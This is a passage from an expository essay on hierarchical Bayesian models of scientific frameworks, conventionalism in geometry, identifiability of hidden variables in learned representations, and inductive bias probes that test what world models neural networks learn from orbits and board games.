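3. Each specific theory gives a probability, $P(d \mid h)$, to the data.
4. Within each framework, Bayes' rule updates the specific theories.
5. The likelihood of a framework is the average likelihood of its specific theories, weighted by the probabilities it gives them:

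$$P(d \mid T) = \sum_h P(d \mid h)\,P(h \mid T).$$

6. Bayes' rule then uses these likelihoods to update the frameworks.

If there are more levels, the last two steps repeat at each one. In the marble example, the frameworks are the two assumptions about the stack, and the specific theories are about the contents of particular bags.

A framework's likelihood is an average over the theories it contains, so a flexible framework can contain a theory that fits the data perfectly and still have a lower likelihood than a stricter framework. The learner in the previous section who divided her probability between two sets of rules for the lamp was using a small hierarchical model. Both sets contained rules that fitted her five trials perfectly, but the trials favoured the stricter set by 4 to 1.

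Karl Popper argued that Bayesians could not prefer a stricter theory in this way. Every straight line is also a quadratic curve, $y = a + bx + cx^2$, with $c = 0$, so the claim that a curve is a line can never be more probable than the claim that it is a quadratic. Henderson and colleagues reply that a framework is a way of generating curves, not the set of curves it generates. Suppose the linear framework has a probability of 0.6 and the quadratic framework 0.4, and that a tenth of the quadratic framework's probability goes to lines. The probability that the curve is a line is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, and the probability that it is a quadratic, counting lines as quadratics, is 1. The claim that the curve is a line is still the less probable claim, as Popper said, but the linear framework is more probable than the quadratic framework.

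On this view, two scientists can accept the same line and still have different frameworks. The data will support the line to different degrees for each of them, because each compares it with different alternatives.

### Polynomials or waves

Henderson and colleagues show how evidence can affect a third level of a model. They generated points from the cubic curve $100(x-3)(x-12)(x-17)$ and added random noise. The lowest level of their model contains particular curves, and the middle level determines how many terms a curve has. The top level contains two ways of constructing curves, from powers of $x$ (polynomials) or from waves of different frequencies (a Fourier series). Each way has a prior probability of 0.5.

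With only a few points, the Fourier framework was ahead. As points accumulated, the polynomial framework correctly overtook it, since a polynomial had generated the data. Both frameworks can approximate a curve as closely as one likes, so the result depended on how much of its probability each framework had given to curves near the points, not on whether it contained a curve that fitted.

A learner who followed the rules perfectly would therefore have favoured the wrong framework for a while. She could recover because she kept both frameworks in the calculation and counted every data point.

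### Learning the pattern before the details

*Structured Priors for Structure Learning* (Mansinghka, Kemp and colleagues, 2012; first published in 2006) tested a learner that looks for particular facts and a general pattern in them at the same time, rather than establishing many of the facts first. In one simulation, the data were medical records in which diseases caused symptoms. The learner assumed only that conditions fall into one or more classes, and that the chance of a causal link between two conditions depends on their classes. It was not told which conditions were diseases and which were symptoms, or even that there were two kinds.

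Henderson and colleagues report that, with 16 conditions, the correct schema, in which links run from diseases to symptoms, was dominant after only 20 examples. Those examples were too few to tell which disease caused which symptom, but after a few more the learner could identify the links almost perfectly. A second learner, which initially gave every possible network the same probability, also inferred links from symptoms to diseases and from one symptom to another.

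A learner can identify the general pattern before the details because all the data bear on the pattern. Suppose 6 of the 16 conditions are diseases and 10 are symptoms. Of the 16 × 15 = 240 possible one-way links, 60 run from a disease to a symptom. Data from twenty patients might make it clear that the real links are among those 60, yet leave each of the 60 in doubt. Similarly, Kemp and colleagues' learner can draw two marbles from each of 32 bags, get 22 mixed pairs, and become fairly sure that bags are usually mixed while remaining unsure about any particular bag.

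Mansinghka and colleagues describe the result a little more cautiously, writing that the learner began to classify the conditions accurately at 20 examples and predicted specific links accurately by 80. A harder test used 21 variables in three classes (risk factors, diseases and symptoms) from a model of liver disease that medical experts had designed. Even after 1,000 examples, the learner found only two classes, one containing four of the five diseases and the other containing everything else. The learner still matched the true probabilities better than the one with no preference among networks.

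A schema of this kind also changes what later observations support. Henderson and colleagues imagine a doctor who finds that people who work in a factory often have chest pain. The simplest explanation is that the work causes the pain directly. But if her schema allows behaviour to cause only diseases, and diseases to cause only symptoms, she has to look for a disease that connects the two. If no known disease fits the rest of her data, the correlation becomes evidence for an unknown one. This works well if the schema is right, but Griffiths and Tenenbaum warn that a learner with the wrong abstract theory can draw false conclusions about a new system even after extensive experience.

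Researchers have applied the method to other kinds of framework. Tenenbaum, Griffiths and Kemp, in *Theory-based Bayesian models of inductive learning and reasoning*, describe a learner that receives a list of animals and their properties and compares organizing the animals as a branching tree, in a single line or in separate groups. The tree accounts for the properties best. Biologists made a similar choice when they replaced the "great chain of being", which ranked living things in a line, with Linnaeus's branching classification. But Tenenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not learn some richer theories, such as the one people use to work out which blocks make a toy machine light up.

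### One process or two?

These models bear on an old dispute about whether frameworks change in the same way as the claims made within them. Carnap held that they do not, because people choose a framework for practical reasons such as simplicity. Thomas Kuhn also argued, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), that replacing a *paradigm*, the shared framework of a scientific community, is quite unlike choosing between theories within it. Imre Lakatos objected that this made scientific revolutions a matter of "mob psychology". Popper and Quine each thought that frameworks and claims change by the same process. Popper took it to be conjecture and refutation, and Quine took it to be adjusting the whole web of belief with as little disturbance as possible.

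Henderson and colleagues think both sides are partly right, and propose the slogan "Many levels, one dynamical principle". In their model, Bayes' rule governs every level, as a defender of one process would expect. But the data bear on a framework only through the specific theories it generates, so the evidence for frameworks is less direct. Simplicity can also appear to decide between frameworks, as Carnap thought, but its influence comes from the average likelihood and therefore from the data.

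The curve-fitting example refutes the claim that scientists can have no evidence for a change of framework. It is a weaker objection to Carnap, who could reply that somebody put polynomials and Fourier series into one model, gave each a probability of 0.5 and decided how each would distribute its probability over curves. In his terms, that model is a larger framework within which the choice between the two is an internal question, and the external question is now whether to adopt the larger framework.

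The model's preference for simplicity depends on how each framework spreads its probability across theories, as well as on the data. Henderson and colleagues note that the preference could disappear if a complex framework concentrated its probability on the theories that happened to fit the data best.

Kuhn could object that a paradigm includes more than a list of possible theories. Henderson and colleagues agree that it may also involve particular instruments, methods and goals, and they model only the part that generates theories. Their calculation requires every framework to assign a probability to the same data $d$. This is easy when the data are points on a graph or positions of a planet. It is harder when scientists need some of their physics to decide what the reading is, as Reichenbach argued about the pressure gauge. Two groups with different physics would first have to find a description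 of the observation that both could accept.

### What stays fixed

A more general reply is that hierarchical models only move the separation between framework and empirical content to a higher level. Henderson and colleagues concede that their model needs a fixed set of theories at the top and fixed rules for generating each lower level, and Kemp and colleagues concede the same. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) presents hierarchical models as explaining where a learner's priors come from, but such models always leave one prior unexplained.

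We can test how much the fixed part matters by adding a third assumption to the marble example: every bag opened so far is one colour, but all the others are half and half. This is Goodman's "grue" again, applied to bags. It predicts the first three bags exactly as well as "every bag is one colour" does. If all three assumptions begin with equal probability, the odds after three bags are 512 to 512 to 1. After one black marble from the fourth bag, the probability that the next is black is

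$$\frac{512 \times 1 + 512 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{1025} \approx 0.75,$$

instead of 0.999. The twelve marbles taught the first learner so much only because her list of assumptions did not include this one, or because she would have thought it very improbable.

The top level also affects which observations are the best evidence for a framework. Suppose a learner can draw 64 marbles, and all the marbles she draws from any one bag are the same colour. If she is choosing only between "every bag is one colour" and "every bag is half and half", drawing 32 marbles from each of two bags favours the first by 2⁶² to 1, while drawing two from each of 32 bags favours it by only 2³² to 1. But in Kemp and colleagues' model, two marbles from each of 32 bags are better evidence that bags in general are uniform, because the model allows for stacks that mix uniform and mixed-colour bags,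 and two bags from such a stack could easily both be uniform.

Perfors, in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, argues that no learner can go beyond the hypothesis space it starts with. If a learner adds new hypotheses by following a rule, the rule already determines a larger space containing every hypothesis the learner could reach. If there is no rule, the new hypotheses appear at random, and nobody can explain how the learner found them. She compares the larger space to all the documents that someone could type on an English typewriter, which include many that will never exist but none in Russian.

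This argument shows that every learner has a limit on what it can represent, but not that every learner has a fixed prior over everything within that limit, which Henderson and colleagues' model requires. An eighteenth-century physicist could perhaps have written down Einstein's equations, given enough time and luck, but he had not assigned them a probability and did not know what they predicted.

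Perfors also argues that some fixed assumptions are more demanding than others. A learner that compares two hypotheses has much more built into it than one that compares every curve of a certain kind. By this standard, hierarchical learning can reduce how much must be built in. Kemp and colleagues' second learner had to assume that $\alpha$ was exactly 1. Their hierarchical learner starts with only a vague expectation about $\alpha$, and they report that changing this expectation has little effect on the overall pattern of its predictions. They hope that researchers can keep adding levels until the assumptions at the top are simple enough to be innate.

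Some of the remaining assumptions are easy to overlook, such as which colours are possible. A learner that has seen only bags of black marbles and bags of white marbles might conclude that every bag is one colour, or that every bag is either all black or all white. If a green marble is then drawn from a new bag, only the first conclusion implies that the rest of the bag is green. But Kemp and colleagues' learner can draw that conclusion only if green is already on its list of possible colours. When Kemp and colleagues modelled the toddlers, they therefore gave the model more shapes, colours and textures than it would see in training, and assumed that it could recognize a new shape as a shape.

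### Constitutive principles and revolutions

Constitutive principles fit less easily into these models than assumptions about marbles do. Once we know what is in a bag, our beliefs about the rest of the stack make no difference to the chance of drawing a black marble. In symbols,

$$P(d \mid h, T) = P(d \mid h).$$

Henderson and colleagues assume this in their main examples and say it holds in many cases. The assumption fails in Friedman's example from Newtonian mechanics. If $h$ is the law of gravitation and $T$ is the laws of motion, $P(d \mid h)$ has no definite value for an orbit $d$, because we can't derive any orbit from the law of gravitation alone.

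The remedy is to use $P(d \mid h, T)$ throughout, which the mathematics allows. We could then compare Newton's second law with the rule that force produces a velocity, and the planet's orbit would be evidence for Newton's law. We can make this comparison only because we have written down a rival to the second law. Hierarchical models are therefore consistent with Putnam's view that observation can count against a framework principle when an alternative is available. They also let us calculate how strongly it counts.

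The philosopher John Earman distinguishes two kinds of scientific revolution. In a weak revolution, the new theory was already among the possibilities, although nobody had stated it. A strong revolution adds a new possibility. The doctor who concludes that there must be an unknown disease has gone through a small weak revolution, since her schema always allowed for more diseases. Henderson and colleagues claim to explain only weak revolutions. They add that strong ones may be rare, because historians usually find that older frameworks guided the change.

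So a single process can revise every level of a model's hierarchy, however abstract, but Carnap and Kuhn can still claim that changing the hierarchy itself requires a second process. How often science needs that second process depends on what earlier scientists' hierarchies contained, which is hard to establish from the historical record. For example, if nineteenth-century physicists already had a way of generating theories in which matter curves space, general relativity would be a weak revolution, meaning one within the existing hierarchy. It would be a strong revolution, one that changed the hierarchy, if they had only the mathematics of curved spaces.

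Even if we can observe every prediction a learner makes, it may be hard to establish whether the learner holds a framework assumption as a separate belief. Kemp and colleagues describe a hierarchical Bayesian learner that sees marbles drawn from bags and forms beliefs about bags in general as well as about each bag. They point out that an ordinary Bayesian learner with the right prior over the contents of all the bags together would, after seeing the same marbles, make exactly the same predictions about the next colour. That prior would look extremely complicated, and no part of it would correspond to a separate belief about bags in general.

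## When data cannot reveal which assumptions are in use

Kemp and colleagues' hierarchical learner and its ordinary counterpart make the same predictions about marbles. A model is *identifiable* if the available data or behaviour can determine which of several models or assumptions is in use, so neither learner is identifiable here. Geometers faced the same problem long before learning machines existed, and their version is the easiest to picture.

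### Curved space or shrinking rods

Poincaré, in *Science and Hypothesis*, describes a world inside a large sphere of radius $R$. The absolute temperature at distance $r$ from the centre is proportional to $R^2 - r^2$, so it falls to zero at the surface. Every body's length is proportional to its temperature, whatever its material, and a body that moves immediately takes on the temperature of its new location.

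Suppose $R = 1$ and a measuring rod is 0.01 long at the centre. At distance $r$ it is only $0.01(1-r^2)$ long, so the number of rods that fit end to end between the centre and $r$ is

$$\frac{1}{0.01}\int_0^r \frac{ds}{1-s^2} = 50\,\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

That makes 55 rods to the halfway point, 147 to 0.9, 265 to 0.99 and 380 to 0.999. The number grows without limit, so the inhabitants conclude that their world is infinite. They also find that a circle drawn halfway out is 419 rods around and 55 from centre to edge. The ratio is about 7.6, but in Euclidean geometry it would be 2π, or about 6.3.

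The inhabitants can't detect the shrinking with light, because Poincaré gives the sphere a refractive index inversely proportional to $R^2 - r^2$. Light therefore slows down in the same proportion as the rods shrink, and takes the same time to cross a rod anywhere. Its rays bend into arcs of circles, which are also the paths that need the fewest rods. The inhabitants can predict every measurement correctly whether they assume that space is flat and the rods shrink, or that the rods keep their length and space has the geometry of Nikolai Lobachevsky, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees.

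Real heat would be detectable, because copper expands more than wood and rods of the two materials would give different measurements. Reichenbach (1957), in *The Philosophy of Space & Time*, calls such a force *differential*. A *universal* force affects all materials in the same way, and no wall can block it. In his example, an opaque plane lies below a glass surface that is flat except for a hemispherical hump, and light from overhead casts the shadow of everything on the glass onto the plane. A universal force on the plane makes every rod there exactly as long as the shadow that would fall in that place.

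If the hump has radius 1, someone on the glass who measures the circle 60 degrees down from the top gets about 1.05 from the top to the circle and 5.44 around it, a ratio of 5.2. Someone on the plane gets the same numbers for the circle's shadow, because the force shortens rods that point towards the middle (by half at the shadow). So people on the plane also report a hump.

### Convention or hidden fact?

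Poincaré thought that asking whether Euclid's geometry is true was like asking whether the metric system is true. He called the axioms of geometry "definitions in disguise". Experiments with solid bodies help people choose a convenient geometry, but they measure only the bodies, not space itself. Poincaré expected that if astronomers ever found a star whose parallax had a sign that Euclid's geometry rules out, everyone would change the laws of optics and keep the geometry.

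Physicists did otherwise when they accepted general relativity. Gravity affects all measuring instruments alike, which makes it a universal force in Reichenbach's sense. Giovanelli's *'Geometrization of Physics' Vs. 'Physicalization of Geometry'* explains that Reichenbach held that the theory treats the instruments as free from deforming forces and takes the generally curved geometry they measure as the actual geometry.

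Reichenbach held that the question of whether the plane really has a hump is incomplete. To compare distances in different places, we must first define "the same length", for example by stipulating that a rod keeps its length when moved. He calls such a rule a *coordinative definition*. Under this definition, the plane's shape can be measured, and it has a hump. *Conventional Wisdom and the Plane Truth* (2000) describes his mature view as the claim that there is no fact of the matter about the geometry of physical space.

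A realist will answer that Reichenbach's story starts with a fact that measurements can't reveal, since he tells us that the lower surface is flat and that a force acts on it. The realist can compare this to Brahe, who could not measure the distance of the stars even though they had one. But a better telescope removed Brahe's difficulty, while a universal force would affect every better instrument as well. The realist can also say that nobody has reason to believe in a force with no source and no other effects. That seems right, but Carnap would call it a reason of convenience, and measurements can't decide whether he is entitled to call it that.

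The rule about rods may be a definition or a guess about a hidden fact, but anyone learning the plane's geometry from measurements is in the same position either way. Every test of the plane's shape compares lengths in different places, so they need the rule before they can test any claim about the shape.

### Rotating the hidden causes

Statistical models with hidden variables have the same freedom. Suppose a learner sees photographs of discs that vary in size and brightness. Let $z_1$ be a disc's size and $z_2$ its brightness, each measured in standard deviations from the average, and suppose the two are independent and follow the Gaussian bell curve. A function $g$ turns them into a photograph, $x = g(z_1, z_2)$. Now define two new variables by turning the axes through 45 degrees:

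$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The probability density of the original pair is proportional to $e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$. Since

$$z_1'^2 + z_2'^2 = \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2 + (z_2-z_1)^2}{2} = z_1^2 + z_2^2,$$

the new pair has exactly the same density, so $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ are also independent and Gaussian. To compensate, define a new function that turns the axes back before it makes the photograph:

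$$g'(z_1', z_2') = g\!\left(\frac{z_1' - z_2'}{\sqrt 2},\; \frac{z_1' + z_2'}{\sqrt 2}\right) = g(z_1, z_2) = x.$$

The two models produce the same photographs with the same frequencies. But a disc of average brightness whose size is one standard deviation above average has the coordinates (1, 0) in the first model and (0.71, −0.71) in the second. If only the disc's size changes, both of the second model's variables change.

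Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if each of its variables tracks one factor of this kind. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from the photographs alone. Any two or more independent hidden variables with a probability density can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new variable depend on every old one but leave the joint distribution unchanged. A representation that is disentangled with respect to the old variables is then entangled with respect to the new ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the result holds even with infinite data.

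The variables don't need to be Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues explain that one can stretch non-Gaussian variables until they are Gaussian, rotate them, and then undo the stretching.

Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods of the time by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets whose true factors they knew. They trained each method with six settings and 50 random starting points. The settings and the random starting point seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without using the true factors. They found no sign that disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks.

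The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data. As Locatello and colleagues point out, data from the actual world may have structure that makes the right variables easier to find. Their experiments tested one family of methods on fairly simple images. The results are evidence that the inductive biases of those methods did not reliably pick out the right variables, but better biases or richer data might.

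### What makes hidden causes identifiable

One way to enrich the data is to add a label. Suppose each photograph carries the name of the factory that made the disc, and that one factory's discs have a variance of 4 in size and 1 in brightness. For that factory, the covariance of the rotated variables is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(z_1', z_2') = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(z_2) - \operatorname{Var}(z_1)}{2} = \frac{1-4}{2} = -1.5,$$

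so they are no longer independent. If the learner assumes that the hidden causes are independent within each factory, she can reject the rotated model. The same goes for every other rotation except those that merely swap the axes or reverse their signs. The label is an *auxiliary variable*. Ruling out curved transformations as well takes more labels and further conditions, which Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues set out in "Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA" (2020).

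Interventions can help too. If someone holds the size of the discs fixed and lets only the brightness vary, one variable in the original model stays constant, while both variables in the rotated model change. A learner who knows that the intervention fixed a single cause can again reject the rotated model. "Interventional Causal Representation Learning" (Kartik Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, interventions of this kind determine the hidden causes except for their units and zero points.

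A learner can also restrict the functions she considers. Suppose the two causes are equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so their possible values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The two rotated variables are not independent, because when one is at its extreme the other must be 0. If $g$ has to be linear, the learner cannot bend the diamond back into a square. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that independent non-Gaussian causes are identifiable in linear models, apart from their order and scale. Locatello and colleagues note that no similar result holds in general when the functions can be non-linear.

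In each of these cases, the learner gets an answer by also assuming that the causes are independent within each factory, that the intervention affected only one of them, or that the function is linear.

Zhang and colleagues look for the extra information in the tasks a network has to perform. They treat all variables as having two values, which is how computers store them. For example, a disc has $s = 1$ if it is large and $s = -1$ if it is small, and $b = 1$ if it is bright and $b = -1$ if it is dim. A network could represent each disc by $s$ and $b$. It could also use $s$ and $m = sb$, where $m$ is 1 if the disc is large and bright or small and dim. Both pairs carry the same information, because $b = sm$.

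Zhang and colleagues measure the complexity of a function by its *degree*, the largest number of variables that it multiplies together. Reporting brightness has degree 1 in the first representation and degree 2 in the second, while the reverse is true of reporting whether size and brightness match. If every possible task is equally likely, such differences cancel out as the number of tasks grows, and no representation is simpler overall. They call this a "no free lunch" result for representations.

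They then show that giving even slightly more weight to tasks that are simple in the true variables changes the outcome. A network that minimizes total degree over an unlimited number of such tasks recovers the true variables, apart from their order and signs. With a single task, minimizing degree does not favor recovering them, because solving that task directly is never more complex.

This theorem applies to an ideal network, and a real one may not minimize degree. Zhang and colleagues also show that an unsuitable architecture can lead to the wrong variables even if the network minimizes its own measure of complexity. In a small experiment, they trained two networks to predict how objects fly and collide. Both had almost no error on the training data, but the one with added simple linear or quadratic operations made smaller errors at unfamiliar speeds and sizes.

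The theorem also depends on what makes $s$ and $b$ the true variables. If people mostly set tasks that were simple in terms of $s$ and $m$, the same network would learn $m$ instead of the brightness $b$. Choosing between $b$ and $m$ is like choosing between "green" and "grue", except that here the tasks determine the choice.

### Does whatever varies belong to the framework?

These examples suggest a way to divide any model by comparing all the models equivalent to it. Whatever they share is empirical content, and whatever differs between them is framework. In Poincaré's sphere, the number of rods between two places is empirical content, and the curvature of space is framework. For the photographs, the frequency of each picture is empirical content, and the direction of the hidden axes is framework. Unlike the Ramsey sentence, this criterion doesn't require anyone to write the model in sentences,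 so it could apply to a network.

Two descriptions are equivalent only with respect to specified data. Poincaré imagined adding to his heated sphere some bodies that hardly expand, alongside others that expand a great deal. Rods of the first kind would behave as Euclid's geometry requires, and rods of the second kind as Lobachevsky's does. The inhabitants could no longer say that all rods keep their length, because the two kinds would give different measurements, and they would have to explain the difference, for example by heat. Similarly, the direction of the axes in the photograph example is a framework assumption until labels from a second factory arrive. It then becomes empirical content, even though the model of how discs produce pictures stays the same.

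Whether data can reveal an assumption also depends on which changes to the model are allowed. Reichenbach claimed that any geometry can be made to fit the measurements by adding a suitable universal force. In *The Geometry of Conventionality*, Weatherall and Manchak (2013) found that, if "force" has its standard meaning in physics, a force field can compensate for a change of geometry in Newton's theory of gravitation but not in relativity.

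Their proof for relativity takes two space-times that differ only in a scale factor that varies from place to place. They show that no force of the usual mathematical form can make bodies in one follow the free-fall paths of the other. Patrick Dürr and Yemima Ben-Menahem replied in 2022 that a conventionalist need not accept the proof's assumptions and could, for example, allow universal effects that are not forces in the standard sense.

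Mulder (2026), in *Conventionalism in general relativity?*, argues that the two sides were discussing different claims. Reichenbach claimed that *any* geometry can replace any other. A single counterexample refutes this, so the proof succeeds for standard forces. A more modest conventionalist claims only that each geometry has *at least one* rival that does equally well. The proof rules out some candidates for this rival, but not all. On the invariance criterion, more of the geometry therefore counts as empirical content when only standard forces are allowed than when other universal effects are allowed too.

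The choice of transformations can also hide an assumption. In the photograph example, the criterion counts independence as empirical content only because the original and rotated models both have independent hidden variables and the comparison leaves out models with dependent ones. Replacing brightness with $z_1 + z_2$ and adjusting $g$ to match would produce the same photographs, but the hidden variables would then have a covariance of 1. The photographs therefore provide no evidence that the hidden variables are independent.

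So the criterion gives exact answers for a fixed set of data and a fixed set of transformations, and the answers change when either does. It identifies what varies between equivalent models, which is whatever the permitted data cannot settle. This is slightly different from functional priority, because a framework assumption can affect predictions and still be prior to other claims in the model, as Newton's second law is prior to the law of gravitation.

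### What a learner's predictions can reveal

Framework assumptions that affect predictions can be detectable in a learner's behaviour, though often not in the behaviour one checks first. Suppose two networks predict photographs of discs equally well, but one represents each disc by its size $s$ and brightness $b$, and the other by $s$ and $m$, whether size and brightness match. Each is biased towards rules that use only one of its own variables. Both are then told that a large bright disc earns a prize and a large dim one doesn't. For a small dim disc, the first network predicts no prize, because the disc is dim, while the second predicts a prize, because size and brightness match. The difference in variables didn't affect how well they predicted the photographs, but it changes what they infer from the same two examples.

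A coin gives the simplest case with numbers. Let $p$ be the chance that the coin lands heads. A *Beta*$(a, b)$ prior gives each value of $p$ a density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Beta(1,1) is flat, and Beta(10,10) is concentrated around 0.5. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

$$\frac{a + h}{a + b + n}.$$

| Data so far | Beta(1,1) | Beta(10,10) |
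|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One head | 0.667 | 0.524 |
| Ten heads | 0.917 | 0.667 |

Before any tosses, the two learners would accept the same bets on the first toss. After one head, they would accept different bets on the next, because the prior also determines how much each toss changes a learner's prediction.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem in the 1930s that shows how far this method can go. Suppose a learner gives every sequence of heads and tails a probability that depends only on how many of each it contains, not on their order, and does so for sequences of every length. Then there is exactly one prior $\mu$ over $p$ such that the probability of any particular sequence with $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is

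$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 p^k (1-p)^{n-k}\, d\mu(p).$$

We can calculate the left-hand side from the learner's predictions. The probability of three heads is the probability of a head at the start, times the probability of a head after one head, times the probability of a head after two. For Beta(1,1) this is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and for Beta(10,10) it is 1/2 × 11/21 × 12/22 = 1/7. By the formula, these are also the average values of $p^3$ under the two priors. The averages of $p$, $p^2$, $p^3$ and so on together determine a distribution between 0 and 1, so the learner's predictions after all possible runs of heads determine the prior.

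A few responses don't reveal which assumptions a learner is using. A third learner might believe that $p$, the coin's probability of heads, is either 0.211 or 0.789 (more exactly, $\tfrac12 \pm \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{12}}$), with equal probability. This prior has the same averages of $p$, $p^2$ and $p^3$ as the flat prior, so she and the learner with the flat prior make the same predictions after zero, one or two tosses. An experimenter who stopped there could not detect that her hypothesis space is much smaller. After three heads, the flat prior gives a probability of 0.8 for another head and the two-valued prior gives 0.778. After a hundred heads, the flat prior gives 0.99, but the third learner can never go above 0.789 because neither of her hypotheses makes heads more likely than that.

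The theorem applies only to learners for whom order makes no difference, and we can also check this condition from a learner's predictions. Suppose a learner gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, tails 0.333 after a head, and heads 0.4 after a tail. It then gives heads followed by tails a probability of about 0.17 and tails followed by heads 0.2, so no prior over $p$ can describe it.

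Even a complete set of responses shows only that the learner behaves as if she had a particular prior. De Finetti thought that a coin's unknown chance of landing heads was a fiction, and valued the theorem because it let people keep the calculations without believing that such a chance exists. A learner might store a distribution over $p$, or only count heads and tails and apply the formula. To tell which, we would have to examine the learner's internal workings or find another task on which the two kinds of learner give different responses.

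Testing people also has a practical limit. An astronomer sees one sequence of observations and remembers it, so nobody can find out how she would have responded to a different sequence from the same starting point. Experimenters can avoid this limit with a trained network by copying it and giving each copy different data.

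## Experiments that look for framework assumptions in neural networks

Vafa and colleagues test a trained network with what they call an *inductive bias probe*. The experimenter must first propose a world model, such as the one in which a lamp depends only on where a walker ends up. The probe then measures whether copies of the network learn new tasks as though they relied on that model's states.

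### How the inductive bias probe works

For the walker and the lamp, the procedure would be:

1. Toss a coin for each position to decide whether the lamp is on when the walker ends there.
2. Label some sequences of moves with the result.
3. *Fine-tune* a copy of the network on these examples, which means training it a little further on the new task.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
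5. Start again with a fresh copy and new coin tosses.

Vafa and colleagues used 100 data sets of 100 examples each. Let $\hat m_D$ be the prediction rule that a copy has after fine-tuning on data set $D$, and let $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. As before, $\phi$ assigns each input to a state. The first score measures how far the network *respects* the states, by giving the same prediction for two inputs in the same state:

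$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb E_{X_i, X_j, D}\big[\mathbf 1[\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j)] \;\big|\; \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big].$$

The second measures how far it *distinguishes* them:

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb E_{X_i, X_j, D}\big[\mathbf 1[\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j)] \;\big|\; \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\big].$$

In both, $\mathbb E$ is an average over data sets and pairs of inputs. Three simple learners would get these scores:

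| Learner | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the final position, and has seen a label for each one | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always predicts "off" | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses separately for each sequence | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The learner that always predicts "off" gets a perfect score for respecting the states, so the probe needs a second score for distinguishing them. Even the ideal learner gets only 0.5 on this second score, because two coins land the same way half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative learner.

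Two orbits are almost never in exactly the same state, so for orbits they measure how similar the predictions for two inputs are across data sets:

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb E_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j))^2\big].$$

They then do the same for an "oracle", a simple learner given the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network relies on the same states, it should treat two orbits as similar whenever the oracle does.

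### Orbits and five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues trained the orbit network, which had 109 million parameters, to predict the next position in 10 million simulated solar systems (about 20 billion tokens). On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

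The network did badly on the probe. The new tasks were linear functions of the Newtonian state, and the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our solar system, using the correct forces for 1% of the points. Its predicted forces had the wrong magnitudes and directions.

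They next fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a formula, to summarize its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five formulas, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right),$$

where $m_1$ is one of the two masses and $r$ the distance between the bodies. The same search recovered Newton's law on all five samples when the predictions came from the oracle.

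The evidence indicates that no single law describes the network's predictions. This doesn't mean that the network contains five laws, because a search of this kind returns its best formula even when the predictions follow no simple law. The first formula, in which the force doesn't depend on distance, looks like such a case.

The force test also depends on the planet's mass, which the orbits don't reveal. The force depends on the masses of both the sun and the planet, but a planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so the path of a light planet reveals the sun's mass but not the planet's. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by labelling two points on each test orbit, which is enough to determine the missing factor. The oracle still had an advantage because it received the masses directly, but the researchers got similar results after training a network on pairs of bodies with comparable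 masses, whose movements do reveal both. In the test on our own solar system, they had scaled the forces separately for each orbit, so the planets' masses made no difference.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, cite the orbit study as evidence that predictive networks often fail to learn the mechanisms behind their data, and that difficulty interpreting the networks is not the main problem. But a learner can have the right theory and fail to apply it to a new task, which is one reason for caution. In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of them. The prompt described the orbit but did not identify the other numbers as forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining forces were poor, though any of the models could have stated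 Newton's law if asked.

Fine-tuning might similarly fail to bring out what a network has learned. It can also teach the network something new, so that a good result reflects the fine-tuning rather than what the network had already learned. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers definitions for distinguishing these cases. Vafa and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating the network and the fine-tuning method together as one learner. Their result is therefore about how that combination learns, and fine-tuning the same network another way could give a different result.

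### Positions on a line and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the walker, now with five positions and sequences of 100 moves, and to Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board. They trained networks of five designs to predict the next move. The transformer, the design behind most language models, has direct access to all the earlier moves. The other four keep a running summary that they update with each move. After training, the networks' top predictions were legal moves at least 99% of the time in Othello and always for the walker.

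The next table gives the rescaled scores. The first number in each cell is for a network that started from random weights and was trained only on the probe's small data sets. The second is for a network that was first trained to predict moves.

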